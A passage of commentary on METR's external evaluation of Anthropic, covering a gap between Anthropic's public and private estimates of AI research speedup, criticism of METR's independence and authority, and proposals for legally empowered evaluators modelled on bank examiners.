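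Anthropic also left informative details out of its own public report. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup.

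Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses those ties. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which removes one conflict of interest, but a nonprofit that relies on donors may struggle to inspect every developer.

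The most serious criticism is that evaluators lack authority. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and test its exhaust, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to see an unreleased model's records, and it can't stop the company from using that model. To make evaluators more like bank examiners, a law could guarantee them access, fund them through a charge on all developers, and require them to report their findings, including redacted evidence, to an agency with the power to halt a model's use. Until then, either company can decline to renew the arrangement, and would have the most reason to do so after a damaging discovery.
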